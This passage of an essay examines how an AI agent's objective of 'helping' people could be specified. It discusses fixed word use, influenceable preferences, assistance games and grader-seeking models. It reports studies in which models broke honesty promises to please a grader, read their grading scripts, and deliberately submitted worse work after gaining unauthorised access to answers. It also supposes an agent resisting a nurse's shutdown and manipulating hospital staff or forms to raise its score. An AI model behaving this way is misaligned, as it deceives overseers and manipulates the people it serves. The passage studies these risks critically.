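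Theories of reference offer part of an answer. An AI could use the history of a person's words to identify what she cares about, even where her own ideas are poor. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. This works less well for "ghost", because there are no ghosts for the word to refer to. It also only lets the AI identify what would help her, while Wentworth wants an objective that aims at helping her.

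### Fixing the use of a word at a date

An advantage of fixing the date is that the agent then has no reason to persuade anyone to use "help" differently, because nothing it says now can change how people used the word last March.

But "as speakers used the word" could mean either the things they applied the word to or what the word referred to. In 1800, many doctors thought they helped feverish patients by bleeding them. If an agent's objective is whatever speakers applied "help" to in 1800, it will go on bleeding patients forever. Given a choice between fifteen bleedings and ten acts of real help, it will choose the bleedings, because it counts both equally as help. If its objective is what the word referred to in 1800, it can conclude that the doctors were wrong, as the Greeks were wrong about what was just, and stop bleeding patients.

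The second reading avoids the old errors, but it turns the fixed-use objective into the real-help objective, with some protection against later changes of meaning. It is also much harder to build, because designers could store a million judgments from last March, or freeze a model that has learned to predict them, but either would record what people applied the word to, including their errors.

New cases are difficult on both readings. Suppose a dying man asks to talk to an AI that imitates his late wife, and the agent must decide whether this would help him. If the agent's objective is what people applied "help" to in 1990, there is no answer, because nobody had faced the question then. If its objective is what the word referred to, there may be an answer, but the agent has to find it by reasoning about loneliness and deception, with no guidance from the date.

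Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied the same choice for preferences instead of words. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would rate the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each further showing at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is a gain of 100.

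An AI that uses only Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded those preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he ever stops believing the theories. Updating the record from time to time may not solve this, because after a year of conspiracy theories Bob may well ask for more.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still change what that person wants. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would then no longer want to be one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI and find flaws in all of them. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't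 want, and others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations.

These examples also count against treating real help as a complete solution. What helps a person depends partly on what he wants. Suppose a patient wants to walk in the garden every afternoon. The agent could help him by taking him there. It could also gradually persuade him that he prefers television, and then help him by switching it on. This would be a correct use of the word "help", and he would be getting what he wanted. Designers who object to this need an account of help on which his wants at the end don't determine whether he was helped.

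### Keeping the agent uncertain

Since the 2010s, researchers have developed a more formal version of the idea that people's behavior is evidence of a goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. It gains nothing by tricking the person into approving, because its reward depends on the true goal and not on the person's feedback. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training on human ratings, which can reward an assistant for fooling the raters.

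They tested the approach in a version of the building game *Minecraft*, where the goal was to build a house, one of more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant's help, the simulated player completed about 80% with 158 such actions. Real players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. An agent whose only goal was to stop players from breaking its blocks would have had no reason to remove the others.

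Training was easier in the game than it would be in a hospital because the training program had access to the goal house and could reward the assistant for correct blocks without asking anybody. No program can score an agent by what would really help a patient. If the designers use people's judgments as the score, approval becomes the training signal again.

The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, as Laidlaw and colleagues emphasize. A simulation-raised agent would have built its model mostly from villagers, who thanked it when it helped and complained when it didn't. That model would be inaccurate for patients, who thank even people who haven't helped them, to be polite.

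*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games turn facts about how people behave into standards for how an AI should behave. The assistant can be uncertain which goal a person has, but it assumes there is one to discover. The paper also warns that an AI's inferences about people may stop being true once the AI changes their surroundings, as the agent would by getting the patient interested in television.

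Another objection is that uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction only while it still expects to learn something. Suppose the designers mistakenly gave it an unshakable belief that smiles are perfect evidence of help. After seeing enough smiles, it would be almost certain what help was, and it would be wrong. If a nurse then tried to switch it off, it would think she was making a mistake. It might even resist earlier, so that it could finish learning by itself. Defenders of assistance games answer that if the agent initially assigns the truth some probability and then reasons well, its final view will be right, and the nurse really will be mistaken. That seems correct, but then whether the final view is right depends almost entirely on what the agent initially believes about how people's behavior relates to help.

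### Models that aim at the grader

Companies now train AI models partly by having an automated grader score the models' work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models come to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues approval behaves the same way as one that pursues what the developers want.

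Their early attempts were complicated by the difference between valuing something and using it as evidence of what one values. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents saying that EU law required a certain style of code. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would presumably want it to follow the law, so it was treating the law as evidence of what the leadership wanted. A model that changes its behavior after learning what a grader rewards might likewise be using the grader to find out what people want.

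Højmark and colleagues separated the two by making the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. One copy learned from invented memos and articles that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. With a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's sensitivity to what the grader rewarded seems to have grown during training.

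The paper also describes signs of the same tendency elsewhere. In tests from 2025, intermediate versions of o3 often searched for the script that would grade them and read it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

None of this shows that a deferring agent would behave the same way, because the o3 versions were unfinished models doing programming tasks, and they were following a grader rather than a community's use of a word. But outside speakers who correct an agent's use of "help" are also grading it, so the result makes the critic's worry more plausible. More lessons might not fix the problem because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that predicts its grader well can score as highly as one that wants what its developers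 want. The designers would need cases in which the agent believed that the nurses would approve of one thing but that something else would help.

### How far could an AI move its speakers?

An agent that pursued whatever people label as help would do the most damage if it were good at changing how people talk. The closest evidence comes from experiments on political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive one. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while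 the open conversation moved it by 21.

This experiment measured opinions about a policy rather than how people used words, but its numbers can still be tried in the night-shift example. Suppose the agent scores each message by the share of speakers who call it "help". Covert persuasion that raised every message's share by 1 percentage point would add 0.2 to the agent's score, for a total of 2.2. Open persuasion that raised every share by 21 points would add 4.2, for a total of 6.2. The agent could score 10 by helping ten patients, so at these rates even an agent with the wrong objective would do its job. But this result depends on the agent having only twenty messages. Relabeling becomes the better choice at 39 messages with open persuasion and at 801 with covert persuasion. A hospital's computers can easily send that many in a night, and people who accept that one automatic message is help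 will probably accept the rest.

Other evidence suggests that AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk with it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. They found that AI changed minds more effectively than world championship debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that there is little sign of this persuasiveness outside experiments. One explanation, from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

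The agent's position in the hospital is different. Its job would include talking to the same few dozen nurses every night. People may also change how they use a word more easily than they change an opinion about economic policy. When Facebook called every accepted contact a "friend", hardly anyone objected, and people soon said they had four hundred friends, though most still knew which ones they would ask for a lift to the airport. The agent might not need to argue for a new usage either. If the hospital let it design the form on which nurses record help, it could add a box for automatic messages. Nurses who ticked the box would be calling the messages "help", at least on paper, and the agent's score could reach 22 without anyone changing their mind.
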